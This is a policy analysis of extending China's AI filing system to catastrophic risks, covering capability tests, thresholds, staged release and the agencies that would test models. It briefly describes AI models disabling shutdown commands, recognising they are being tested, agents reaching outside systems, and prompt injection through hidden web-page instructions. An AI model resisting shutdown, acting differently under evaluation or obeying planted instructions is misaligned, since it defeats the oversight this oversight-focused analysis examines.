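A model's behavior can also vary by language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. Training for political content had therefore changed the model most in the language that matters most to Chinese regulators. The filing standard calls for test questions in every language a service supports. A future biology test would need to apply this rule more strictly, because someone seeking dangerous information will use whichever language works.

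Reassuring results on dangerous-capability tests are equally weak evidence about filing. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not complete an attack on a live target because of the technology's limits, which the next version may not have. The abilities missing from the filing standard are no longer hypothetical, since Chinese models already beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and can occasionally complete a simulated attack on a company network.

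Chinese models' lag behind American ones could help Chinese regulators. If the gap is around eight months, dangerous abilities will usually appear in an American model first, and foreign evaluators will have described them before a Chinese company tries to release a model that has them. That gives officials time to prepare a test, provided they follow the foreign results and the gap doesn't close.

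### How often developers publish their results

In October 2026, news reports claimed that nine Chinese companies had published safety assessments at launch for only nine of the 857 AI models they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, which looked for published results that it could match to a particular model. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

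The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found safety test results for 31 of 857 releases, or 3.6%. Nine of these, or 1.1% of the total, had results at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found nothing for 813 releases. The remaining 13 may have had disclosures too vague to count.

SemiAnalysis counted tests of harmful answers, resistance to attacks, toxicity, privacy, refusals and dangerous abilities, but not general claims that a company had tested a model. Even a simple content test would qualify, so companies disclose tests of dangerous abilities less often than safety tests in general. The Russian technology site SecurityLab reports that only three documents covered abilities in hacking or biology, and that GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment. Results for sixteen other models came after launch, with a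 median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349.

The 1.1% figure probably makes the developers look worse than they are. Much of the count must be small models, minor variants and early releases from years when hardly anyone published such tests, and most of those could not cause a catastrophe. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies, so we can't tell from the study how far behind Chinese developers are. It is more telling that 93% of reasoning models, which include the strongest recent ones, had no published results. According to the Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of hacking, biology and loss of control.

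A company that publishes no results may still have tested its models. Zhang and colleagues note reports that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing what it found. Companies may fear that a bad result would hurt sales or attract regulators, and some details would be unsafe to publish. But outsiders can't tell whether a test was any good if they can't see it.

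Cost and incentives also matter. Several people at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai told researchers that American chip restrictions left Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). That explanation is plausible for large agent tests but weak for biology exams, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. The researchers also found that these laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance duty instead of a research priority of their own. If that is right, requiring companies to report results will achieve much more than asking them to volunteer them.

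There are signs of improvement. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), a review of major developers by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risks. Its reviewers still considered disclosures across the industry too narrow and external reviews "far from independent". Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek, a year later, addresses part of that criticism because it covers all three dangers that SemiAnalysis looked for and DeepSeek could not veto the findings. But the results came late, fifteen weeks after the model's release if the 0813 in its name stands for 13 August.

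## How could filing be extended to catastrophic risks?

Chinese regulators could extend filing by making approval depend on tests of a model's capabilities and on its developer's written plan for responding if the model becomes dangerous. Zhang and colleagues would write both requirements into the filing procedure. Hogue-Spears proposes a shorter list of additions and thinks China could make them without a new law. Both proposals leave open many details that would largely determine whether an extended filing system could stop a dangerous release.

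### Frontier safety policies

The written plan Zhang and colleagues have in mind is a frontier safety policy, in which a developer commits to taking specific precautions if its models reach specific levels of dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky, who has written on AI risk for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this structure an "if-then commitment". For example, if a model can give beginners real help with a pathogen, the developer must protect its weights against theft and screen every conversation about virology. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on the plan.

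GB/T 45654-2025 already requires companies to keep certain documents and pass certain tests. Zhang and colleagues would add a safety policy to the documents and catastrophic-risk evaluations to the tests. For instance, companies might have to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations on every new frontier model and report the results. At a minimum, the policy would name several thresholds above the current model's abilities and the precautions for each. Otherwise, a company could wait until its model reached a dangerous level and then set the threshold just above that level.

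Voluntary promises have a poor record. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty AI companies promised to publish safety policies. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty had broken the promise, and that the three Chinese signatories they name, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.ai, had not published one. Anthropic, which published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026.

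Filing the policy with a regulator would fix the first problem, since a company without a policy would get no filing number. It would fix the second only if companies needed approval to weaken a policy they had already filed. Zhang and colleagues do not propose such a rule, and without one a Chinese company could weaken its policy as Anthropic did.

### The four phases of emergency response

Zhang and colleagues base their proposal on a system Chinese officials already use for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, and TC260 adopted the same phases in its 2025 guidelines on generative AI incidents. The table lists the main measures Zhang and colleagues suggest for each phase.

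| Phase | Aim | Measures for dangerous AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make an emergency less likely | Safety policies with thresholds, shared benchmarks, direct contacts between developers and officials |
| Monitoring and early warning | Notice danger early | Regular capability tests, trials with human volunteers, monitoring of suspicious requests, checks by cloud companies for AI copying itself |
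| Response and rescue | Limit the harm | Suspending public and internal access to the model, reporting to regulators |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Investigations that avoid blame, revised policies, practice drills |

Safety policies would mainly serve the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare regular capability tests to the instruments China uses for early earthquake warnings. They compare the proposal as a whole to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

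The comparison is useful for persuading officials because it presents an unfamiliar duty as part of a system they know. It also gives a good reason to act before a disaster. But earthquake instruments are much more dependable than capability tests. A developer that tests its own model benefits from a low result, while the operator of a seismic station does not. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which an earthquake cannot do. Response and rescue would also be harder once a developer had published a model's weights.

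### New standards or a new law?

Hogue-Spears argues that regulators would need only new standards on what triggers a review and what evidence companies must submit. He suggests three additions to filing:

- disclosure of advanced cyber and autonomous abilities
- tighter control of changes after a company retrains a model or connects it to new tools
- conditions on who may use the model, attached to the filing itself

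His list omits biology, although regulators could add it without contradicting his argument. He bases the argument partly on the government's habit of extending existing instruments, which he expects to continue. In 2025, for example, China added an AI clause to its Cybersecurity Law instead of passing a separate AI law.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a new TC260 standard, but they think a national AI law would provide a firmer basis. They point to a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, under which providers would have to assess an AI model's risks before and during deployment.

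Hogue-Spears is probably right about public chatbots, since regulators can change what the assessment covers without amending the Interim Measures. But his argument does not work for models that never become public services, because a technical standard cannot make a company file a model the Measures exempt.

### Cyber tests and staged release

The first extension will probably cover hacking. In a July 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Matt Sheehan predicted that the CAC would "bolt" cyber tests onto its existing content tests. He saw an early sign in a CAC campaign to correct problems in AI apps, after which MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code.

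The MiniMax case also shows the limits of this approach. TC260 could add malware to its list of risks within months, but this would still be a content test, which checks only whether the model refuses. Sheehan's prediction could therefore come true without the CAC running any dangerous-capability evaluations.

Sheehan expects a much stronger reaction if a Chinese company suddenly produces a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Sheehan thinks China would give such a model to government bodies first, then to companies and finally to the public, perhaps releasing the weights as well. He stresses that this would be a big change from current practice. Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected,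 agreed that banks and public infrastructure would get time to fix their systems. He added that in China a government agency, not the developer, would start the process and approve the list of users.

Four ChinaTalk writers estimated the chances of three outcomes for the first Chinese model at this level:

| Writer | Released with little intervention | Released in stages | Kept for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
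| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

These guesses come from colleagues who had been arguing with one another about the question, so the average deserves little weight. The spread is more informative. Irene Zhang ranks the most secretive outcome first because China has a long history of secret strategic projects. Zakaria raised his estimate for a release with little intervention after Kimi K3 came out.

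Staged release works much better against hacking than against biological misuse, because the first users can repair the weaknesses that the model finds. A ministry with a two-month head start could improve its virus surveillance or ask DNA suppliers to screen orders more carefully, but it could not protect a population against an unknown pathogen. Regulators would have to decide whether the public should have access to a model's dangerous biological abilities at all.

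Xu and Sheehan disagree about the last stage, even for hacking. Xu thinks that once the repairs are done, publishing the weights is hardly riskier than selling access, because few groups have the hardware to run such a large model. Sheehan is less confident, because criminal organisations or North Korea could afford the hardware and nobody could monitor what they did with the model. He still doubts that China will restrict open models broadly, given how much they help its companies and its diplomacy. He thinks officials are more likely to run security checks before allowing publication, which is close to what an extended filing would do.

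Some companies have already become more careful without a change in filing. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Z.ai had warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. The government had proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of serious attacks, so the companies had good reason to show restraint. Regulators could use an extended filing to check whether a company has reduced an ability as it claims.

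### What would trigger the extra review?

To extend filing to catastrophic risks, regulators would have to decide what triggers extra review, what evidence companies file, who does the testing, which results count as dangerous, how to respond to those results, and what happens after launch.

Companies currently have to file services that could influence public opinion. Extending every filing to cover catastrophic risks would be impractical, since companies have filed more than 1,200 services and few of them could contribute to a catastrophe. The CAC has also already cut back one kind of review when it had too much work. According to Bit Wise, it relaxed its security assessments of data exports in spring 2024 partly because it could not keep up with the applications, and that August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to make filing cheaper for companies.

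The new rule would therefore need a way to pick out a small number of models. China's draft export controls of October 2026 offer one possibility. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, they count a model as frontier if it has at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10^26 computing operations in training, or ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard.

These measures are easy to check but only loosely related to danger. A small model trained on virology data could be more useful to a terrorist than a huge general one. A leaderboard place depends on the competition, so a model could fall from tenth to eleventh without becoming any safer. A better trigger would combine a limit on training computation with a short, cheap test of biology and hacking for every new model. Exceeding the limit or scoring high on the test would start the full review.

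The rule would also have to apply to each model a company releases, not only the first one it files. Sheehan notes that companies do not register every new version, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have filed far fewer models than they have published online. Hogue-Spears would require a new review when a company retrains a model or gives it new tools, which would close much of this gap. The standard would have to define how much retraining triggers a review, or companies would have to refile very often.

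### What would a company have to file?

The documents companies submit today do not cover dangerous abilities, so TC260 would have to write a format for reporting tests of them. Companies would need to report which version of the model they tested, with which tools, for how long and how many times, and the format should require the full logs.

The logs are the most important part. Zhang and colleagues cite governance researcher Jonas Schuett's warning that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially. A company can write a reassuring summary of a weak test, but would find it much harder to fake convincing logs of a thorough one. The logs might also show that the model had recognised that it was being tested.

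A published format also helps companies. Hogue-Spears argues that firms launch faster when they know in advance what evidence they need. Some results would have to stay confidential, since a detailed account of how a model solved a laboratory problem could help someone trying to cause harm.

### Who would test the model?

Today, both the company and officials test a service. According to Sheehan, officials have historically received test accounts and API access, but not the model's weights.

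This access is enough for a content test. To measure ability, testers would need a version without trained refusals, or permission to train the refusals away. If the company plans to publish the weights, testers should be able to do anything that someone who downloads them could do, including retrain the model on dangerous material. The new rules would have to require companies to provide this access. They would also have to set security standards for the testers' computers, because the testers would hold a more dangerous version of the model than the company would release to the public.

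The rules would also have to specify who may run the tests and who pays the testers. Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in 2026, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes its targets as concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. It is uncertain whether any Chinese agency could run the harder tests soon.

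### Which results would count as dangerous?

The existing thresholds are 90% for acceptable answers and 95% for refusals. There is no official threshold for ability, though the voluntary yellow and red lines from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI could serve as a first draft of one.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether developers or regulators should set the thresholds. Developers know their models better and can revise a threshold quickly, but they have a reason to set it high. A regulator's threshold would be the same for every company, but it could soon be out of date, and companies might train their models to score just below it. A reasonable compromise would be for regulators to set minimum requirements for biology, hacking and self-replication, and for developers to add stricter or more detailed thresholds in their own policies.

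Whoever sets the threshold also has to set the number of attempts. Suppose a model passes the hacking test if it completes no more than one in ten simulated attacks. A model with a true success rate of 20%, twice the limit, would pass about 38% of the time in a test of ten attempts, but only about 5% of the time in a test of 50. Longer tests cost more, but with only ten attempts, chance would largely determine whether a model near the limit passed.

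### What would follow a bad result?

Today a company can resubmit a service as often as it likes. This makes sense for content risks, because a model that has learned to refuse better has improved by the standard's measure.

Unlimited retries would be a serious weakness in tests for dangerous abilities. If the company in the example above submitted the same model for three independent ten-attempt tests, it would have about a 76% chance of passing at least one. A new rule would have to count the earlier results or require evidence that the company had changed something. The company would have to remove the ability, for instance by retraining without the relevant data, or protect the model well enough that people could not use the ability. Better refusals would not be enough, because the test would measure what the model can do without them.

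The consequences should therefore depend on the test result. A model with a worrying biology score might launch with strong external filters. A model that is good at hacking might launch without tools for running code, or only for verified users. The Interim Measures already let regulators suspend services, but nothing sets out these intermediate steps.

Regulators can also be too cautious. In one of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios, officials who share responsibility for a powerful model keep evaluating it because nobody wants to approve its release. The incentive is realistic, and Sheehan says some companies had to hold back releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first rules. A time limit on evaluations would help, provided regulators could extend it by giving specific reasons.

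### What would happen after launch?

The CAC can already inspect or suspend a service after launch. TC260's voluntary emergency guidelines recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and sort incidents into four levels of severity.

Regulators would have to make some of this binding. They would need a list of changes that require a new review, a schedule for repeating tests as attackers find better methods, and deadlines for reporting incidents. They would also need to keep checking that conditions on access are met. Hogue-Spears expects real-name registration and logging to become part of the filing for the most capable models. Both would help investigators trace a dangerous user, but they would also give the state a detailed record of what people ask, which it could use for much more than preventing catastrophes.

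### An invented case

Suppose a Chinese company has just trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and plans to open a chatbot and publish the weights. Its engineers have already been using the model on the company's own code for three months. Nobody has tested the model for dangerous abilities or behavior, but tests would show that it can solve virology laboratory problems that defeat most graduate students, that it completes about 40% of simulated attacks on a company network, and that it occasionally disables a command to shut it down.

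Under the existing rules, the company files in June. It asks the model 1,000 questions, and 960 of the answers are free of the 31 risks. The model refuses 97% of the questions it should refuse and answers nearly all the others. Provincial officials try the test accounts and ask mostly about politics. In August, the company receives its filing number and opens the chatbot to the public. It does not need the number to publish the weights, so it puts them online in June. The draft export rules could require a licence to publish them, although The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source technology would get streamlined procedures.

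Now suppose regulators have extended filing. The model's size triggers the review, and the company hands over its safety policy, its test logs and a version of the model without trained refusals. The testers run 50 simulated attacks, and the model completes 19, far above the limit of five. It also beats the expert baseline in biology. The testers cannot rule out that the model would help a beginner, because a trial with hundreds of volunteers would take too long, so they assume it would. The shutdown tests are inconclusive because the logs show that the model often recognised it was being tested.

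The company then has to add a separate filter for biology questions, deny unverified users the tools for running code, and report again before giving the chatbot more autonomy. What happens to the weights depends on whether the extension covers them.

| | Today's filing | Extension to services only | Extension to services and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Opens in August | Opens in October with filters and limited tools | Opens in October with filters and limited tools |
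| Weights | Online in June | Online in June | Held back until the company removes the dangerous abilities and testers cannot restore them |
| Engineers' use before filing | No outside check | No outside check | No outside check |
| Similar open model from abroad | Available | Available | Available |

Extending the review only to services would improve the chatbot but barely reduce the danger of biological misuse, since a capable group could download the weights and run the model without the filters. This is the main weakness in both proposals if regulators apply them only through Article 17. Hogue-Spears recognises that deciding what to do about open weights would be hardest, partly because they are China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad.

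Covering weights would change the result much more, though not completely. The company might publish a smaller model, or one trained without the most dangerous biology data. Testers might fail to restore an ability that somebody else later restores with more time. If a foreign developer published a similar model, the Chinese rule would have delayed a Chinese company without keeping the ability away from anyone. That is a reason for international agreement on open models, but the Chinese check would still have some value because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

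In any version, officials would probably not block the chatbot over the inconclusive shutdown tests. Allowing it with less autonomy is much easier to defend than blocking it on weak evidence. Allowing it would be a sensible decision for a chatbot, but it does nothing about the three months in which the engineers used the model with full access to their own systems.

### The European Union and California

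The European Union and California also want developers to plan for catastrophic risks, but they rely mainly on the developers' own frameworks. Zhang and colleagues describe both approaches as closely related to the policies they propose for China.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the binding duties of the EU's AI Act, while others must show this another way. Signatories write a safety framework before they put a model on the market. In it, they must set risk levels based on the model's abilities, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and estimate when a model might exceed the highest level. They must also report any serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

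California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do when a model passes a threshold. They must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Neither system makes a launch wait for an official to approve the model. Chinese officials can hold back a launch, but they do not ask for thresholds or plans. An extended filing would combine China's approval step with those requirements, so officials could reject a policy with absurdly high thresholds before the model reached the public. The drawback is that companies would depend on the judgement, speed and honesty of one regulator.

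California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, so researchers, journalists and competitors can criticise them. China could also require publication without weakening its own system. The CAC currently publishes little more than the names of the services that pass, so outsiders would have no way to find out if it accepted a poor safety policy. The EU and California also put the duty on the model's developer, while filing puts it on the provider of a service. This matters for dangers that arise before any service exists.

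### Does a launch check come too late?

The main objection to using filing is that the worst dangers may arise inside the laboratory, before a company files anything. A model could escape during training, as when OpenAI's agents briefly reached outside systems in 2026, or a thief could copy its weights. In the hypothetical case, a loss of control in the first three months would have happened before the review began.

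Zhang and colleagues argue that a company's safety policy would apply during development, even though officials would check it at launch. The company would commit in advance to test its models at set intervals and to tighten security when a model neared a threshold. If a model became critically dangerous, the company would restrict both internal and public access. Filing would pressure companies to adopt a policy, because they could not launch their next product without one.

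This is a good answer for companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release new models often and need public users in China. They would risk a delayed launch if they ignored their own policies. It is weaker for a laboratory with no public product, since withholding a filing number would not affect it. It also depends on the CAC learning what happened months earlier. The CAC could require companies to include dated test results from the training period in their files, but a dishonest company could leave out bad results. Zhang and colleagues accept that company self-reporting can lead to secrecy, and that safety policies work poorly against dangers nobody has thought to test for.

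The objection is weaker for biological misuse. People outside the company usually need access to a model before they can misuse it, so a check shortly before release comes at about the right time, as long as it includes the weights and the company keeps them secure until then.

For loss of control, China would need an earlier check. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it begins, so a rule could require the developer to submit its safety policy at that point. Filing could not provide the legal basis, because the Interim Measures exempt research, but new legislation might. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the agency was speeding up legislation to supervise AI models throughout their life cycle. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành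 bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, he also said that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and promised a transition period and room for trial and error. That account mentions no thresholds or compulsory tests. If the legislation required a safety policy before a large training run, the CAC could later check at filing whether the company had followed it.

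## Who would run the tests, and what would they put first?

If China added catastrophic risks to filing, the CAC would decide which services could launch, but other organisations would probably do much of the testing. The CAC already has power over launches and long experience with content, but it is other Chinese organisations that have published tests for hacking, biology or loss of control.

| Body | Power over a launch | Relevant expertise | Record on catastrophic risks |
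|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Can refuse or suspend a public service | Content, and cybersecurity through its technical centres | No publicly known tests |
| TC260 | Writes the standard that companies follow | Safety standards | Warnings in three frameworks, no test in the filing standard |
| MIIT | None in filing | Industry, telecoms, software flaws | A planned benchmark that names neither biology nor loss of control |
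| CAICT, under MIIT | None | Testing models and agents | Published hacking tests, and a wider benchmark since February 2026 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None | Building and testing frontier models | Published tests in seven risk areas |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | None | Only through its members | No tests of its own |
| Ministries of public security and state security | None in filing, though the police enforce network-security rules | Hacking, intelligence, handling secrets | Public warnings about agents, no publicly known tests |

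### The CAC and TC260

The CAC has good access to China's leaders. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the general office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body above the agency, and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, has a position on the same commission. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of how China and the United States each divide responsibility for AI, therefore predicts that the CAC's threat assessments would reach top leaders quickly.

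For technical work, the CAC relies on bodies such as CNCERT, the national centre for responding to cyber emergencies, which organised the drafting of version 2.0 of the Safety Governance Framework. In March 2026, CNCERT warned that attackers could hide instructions in a web page to trick OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands and open files on its user's computer, into leaking data. That experience would help with tests for loss of control, because testers need to know how agents get around their limits, but it would be of little use for judging a model's advice on biological viruses.

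TC260 has started to bring the scattered expertise together. On 20 March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, which took over this work from a group on emerging technologies that also covered quantum computing. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. The four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. A regulator would need most of these people to run a serious test of hacking or agent behaviour.

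The group's plans are less ambitious than its membership. TC260 listed six priorities for 2026:

- classifying and grading AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate people
- agent safety
- guardrails
- protecting data and personal information

Work on agent safety could lead to tests for loss of control, and work on guardrails could make it harder to get weapons advice from a chatbot. But no item on the list calls for measuring what a model can do without its guardrails. At the first meeting, Zhou, the group's chair, asked members to anticipate frontier risks, so Zhou at least seems to want more than the list contains.

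### Two benchmarks under one ministry

Two benchmarks connected with MIIT, the industry ministry, cover different dangers. CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 in February 2026. Its new frontier safety category covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

In July, another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, invited companies and experts to help build a second benchmark. Chen lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It is supposed to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, so the centre probably took its list from there. If it did, the new benchmark will also leave out biological weapons and loss of control.

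The July benchmark would still improve on the filing test in one respect, because it includes automated stress testing against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. A company preparing to file needs to ask each question only once. If weapons questions were added to the new benchmark, a model that refuses them only when they are asked plainly would do worse on it than on the filing test.

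CAICT's benchmark is closer to what a catastrophic-risk test needs, but its published results cover less than it planned. In 2025 CAICT published results only on hallucinations and coding models, a narrower range than its original 2024 framework. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

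The filing rules don't require companies to pass either benchmark. MIIT helped issue the Interim Measures, but the CAC runs the filing procedure and would have to adopt an MIIT test before a bad score could delay a launch.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and CnAISDA

Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the technically best qualified to run the tests. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst writing in Asia Society's conference report from Shanghai, points out that the Laboratory trains large models itself. Its staff know how to work with a model's internal data, with versions saved during training, and with the ways safety training affects a model's abilities. An outsider who can only send questions to a finished model learns much less. The Laboratory also maintains OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks.

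The same experience creates a conflict of interest, since the Laboratory develops its own models and would be examining those of other developers. To test properly for dangerous abilities, it would need a version of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's model without trained refusals, possibly before release. Those companies would have good reason to worry about their trade secrets. Triolo found little public evidence that the Laboratory has a legal right to demand such access, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

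CnAISDA, a possible alternative, does not test models itself, although several of its members do, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its founders launched it in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

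Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted a voice in international discussions. CnAISDA also gives experts who worry about catastrophic risks more standing in China, which could matter if the CAC asks for advice. But it would need staff, secure computers and a legal mandate before it could examine models for filing.

Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, propose a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. It would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators, and sort models by capability and how far they could spread. The scholars don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly. The centre would examine releases that filing misses, but it would still need the power to delay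 a release.

### Who could handle dangerous biology?

Biology is the largest gap in expertise. Asia Society's list of Chinese bodies with a stake in frontier AI includes regulators, planners, diplomats, police, intelligence agencies and the military, but no health or biosecurity agency. The leaders of WG9 come from AI, telecoms and cybersecurity organisations. Wang Lihong, a CAC official, said in September 2026 that AI had lowered barriers in biology and genetics. But according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, she connected this with breaches of research ethics, a much milder danger than a biological weapon.

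In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear arsenal, has worked with national laboratories since April 2024 to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. Asia Society says that Chinese technical institutions do not appear to have comparable links with biosecurity experts, or with police channels that could allow classified tests. The American arrangement covers nuclear and radiological risks, so it does not show that biology tests would be easy.

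China has people who understand dangerous pathogens. Its health authorities supervise laboratories that handle them, and both the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the military employ virologists. It is unclear whether any of these experts would take part in filing.

Specialists would not be needed at every stage. Concordia AI, which is not a state laboratory, has already tested a DeepSeek model on biology benchmarks. Ordinary evaluators could therefore give each new model a set of published exams and pass only the strongest models to specialists. The specialists would write harder questions about specific pathogens, judge the answers and keep both on secure computers. The CAC would need to know only the score, how sure the specialists were, and what safeguards they recommended. This would limit how many people saw a dangerous answer, but the CAC would have to trust experts whose work it could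 not check.

### Expertise and authority in both countries

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The people who know how to evaluate a frontier model usually have no authority to give orders, and the agencies with that authority lack specialists. In China, no single body combines skill in evaluating models with authority over cyber, military and industrial policy.

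The gap is partly deliberate. Xi Jinping has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Cai Qi has influence over the CAC through the party commission above it. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy and the state planning agency, while another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, manages the industrial side, which includes MIIT. Agencies advance overlapping plans and check one another. A test that needed the CAC's authority, MIIT's testers and the security ministries' secure computers would require people who answer to different leaders to cooperate.

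The evidence for open rivalry over AI testing is weak. MIIT's July benchmark covers much of what the CAC already covers, and the centre behind it said that current frameworks did not meet complex needs. MIIT could be seeking influence, or, as an industry ministry, it could simply be helping companies meet the existing rules. Several of the agencies can also use WG9 to agree on a common test.

In the United States, CAISI has the most expertise in testing frontier models, but it does not license them, and companies cooperate voluntarily. A June 2026 executive order set up classified tests of advanced hacking ability and encourages developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Asia Society describes a struggle over who leads. The White House removed a newly appointed head of CAISI four days into the job, and officials reportedly told the centre in June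 to pause publication of its evaluations. The pause can't have been complete, since CAISI published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July.

China's regulator can stop a launch, but China has no evaluator comparable to the capable one in the United States, which lacks that power. If Chinese leaders wanted to build that testing capacity, it may be easier than introducing licensing in the United States, since a government can hire testers and sign contracts with laboratories faster than it can persuade a legislature and an industry to accept a licensing system.

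### Politics, growth and security

The agencies also want different things from a test. Some evidence for this is solid, but most predictions about how these differences would affect testing are guesses.

| Body | What is documented | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Its head holds a senior propaganda post, and its launch test concentrates on content | Officials would neglect biology when staff were short |
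| MIIT, planners and local governments | Their jobs include promoting industry, investment and employment | They would press testers to pass an important company's model |
| Security ministries and the military | Military groups track commercial breakthroughs for military users | They would use test results to choose models to keep for themselves |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | It builds models as well as testing them | It would favour its own models or learn from competitors' |

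The CAC's incentives favor testing for content over catastrophic risks. If a chatbot insults a leader, users can post a screenshot within minutes, and superiors will ask who approved the service. If a test misses a model's ability to help with a pathogen, probably nothing will happen for years, perhaps ever. An official with ten staff and 50 services waiting would be tempted to assign nine of the staff to content. Contacts close to the regulators told Asia Society's researchers in Shanghai that "safety" in practice meant security and information control, and that misuse of biological or other weapons received comparatively little attention.

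That is good evidence of the CAC's current priorities, but weaker evidence of what it would do under orders. The agency's place in the party makes it responsive to whatever the leadership asks for. If Cai Qi's office demanded a biology test, the order would probably matter more than the propaganda background of the agency's head.

Pressure for economic growth could distort the tests more subtly. According to Asia Society's researchers, higher authorities judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Provincial cyberspace offices review filings first, and a province's best-known AI company may be one of its main achievements. The researchers also report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups. Where the state owns shares, a failed test would hurt it as well as the company. No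 published case shows an official passing an unsafe model for this reason, and local offices can be strict about the same companies' content.

The security agencies present the opposite difficulty, because they may want the dangerous abilities that the tests are meant to detect. A test of hacking ability, for example, identifies the models that are best at finding weaknesses in other people's computers. Since 2018, the Chinese military has had small groups in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an that look for useful commercial technology and connect its makers with military users. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. His ministry would have an obvious use for an equivalent Chinese model, at least in defence.

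This need not make the public less safe. A security agency that wanted exclusive use of a model would want to keep it from criminals and foreign governments, so it might support a strict launch test. The risk is that it would copy the model to its own systems, remove the safeguards and let agents work there without outside supervision. The filing system does not cover such use. The American system has a similar tension. Asia Society expects the National Security Agency, which both attacks and defends computer networks, to insist on a role in deciding when models are released.

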